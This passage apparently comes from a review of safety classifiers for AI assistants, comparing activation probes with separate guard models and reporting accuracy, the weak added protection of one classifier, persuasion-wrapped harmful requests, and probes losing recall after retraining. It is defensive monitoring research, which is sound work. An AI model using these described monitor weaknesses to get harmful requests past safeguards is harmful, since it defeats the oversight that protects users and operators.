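The last classifier caught the most, but its scores closely followed each assistant's decision to refuse, so it may add little protection against requests the assistant is willing to answer. Karne found the same problem with separate guards. The linear probe's one clear advantage over the text classifier was in ranking harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments.

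### Access and retraining

A company that rents an assistant through an API usually cannot get the activations a probe needs, but it can run part of a small open model as a separate guard. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) cut off a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at a middle layer and trained a classifier with 897 parameters on the output. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.95. The test was probably easy, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the classifier could have learned to tell them apart by style. The company also has to pay for an extra forward pass, which a probe on the assistant would avoid.

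A probe is also tied to one version of the assistant, because further training can change what the activations represent. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes to four base models and applied them to the versions trained to follow instructions. In three model families, recall at a 1% FPR was at most 0.07 lower than with a probe fitted to the new version. In the fourth, Gemma 3, recall was 0.175, compared with 0.751 for a newly fitted probe. Fitting a new probe restored the accuracy and took only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The operator would still have to test the new probe and reset its threshold after every update to the assistant, whereas an update does not affect how a separate guard classifies prompts.
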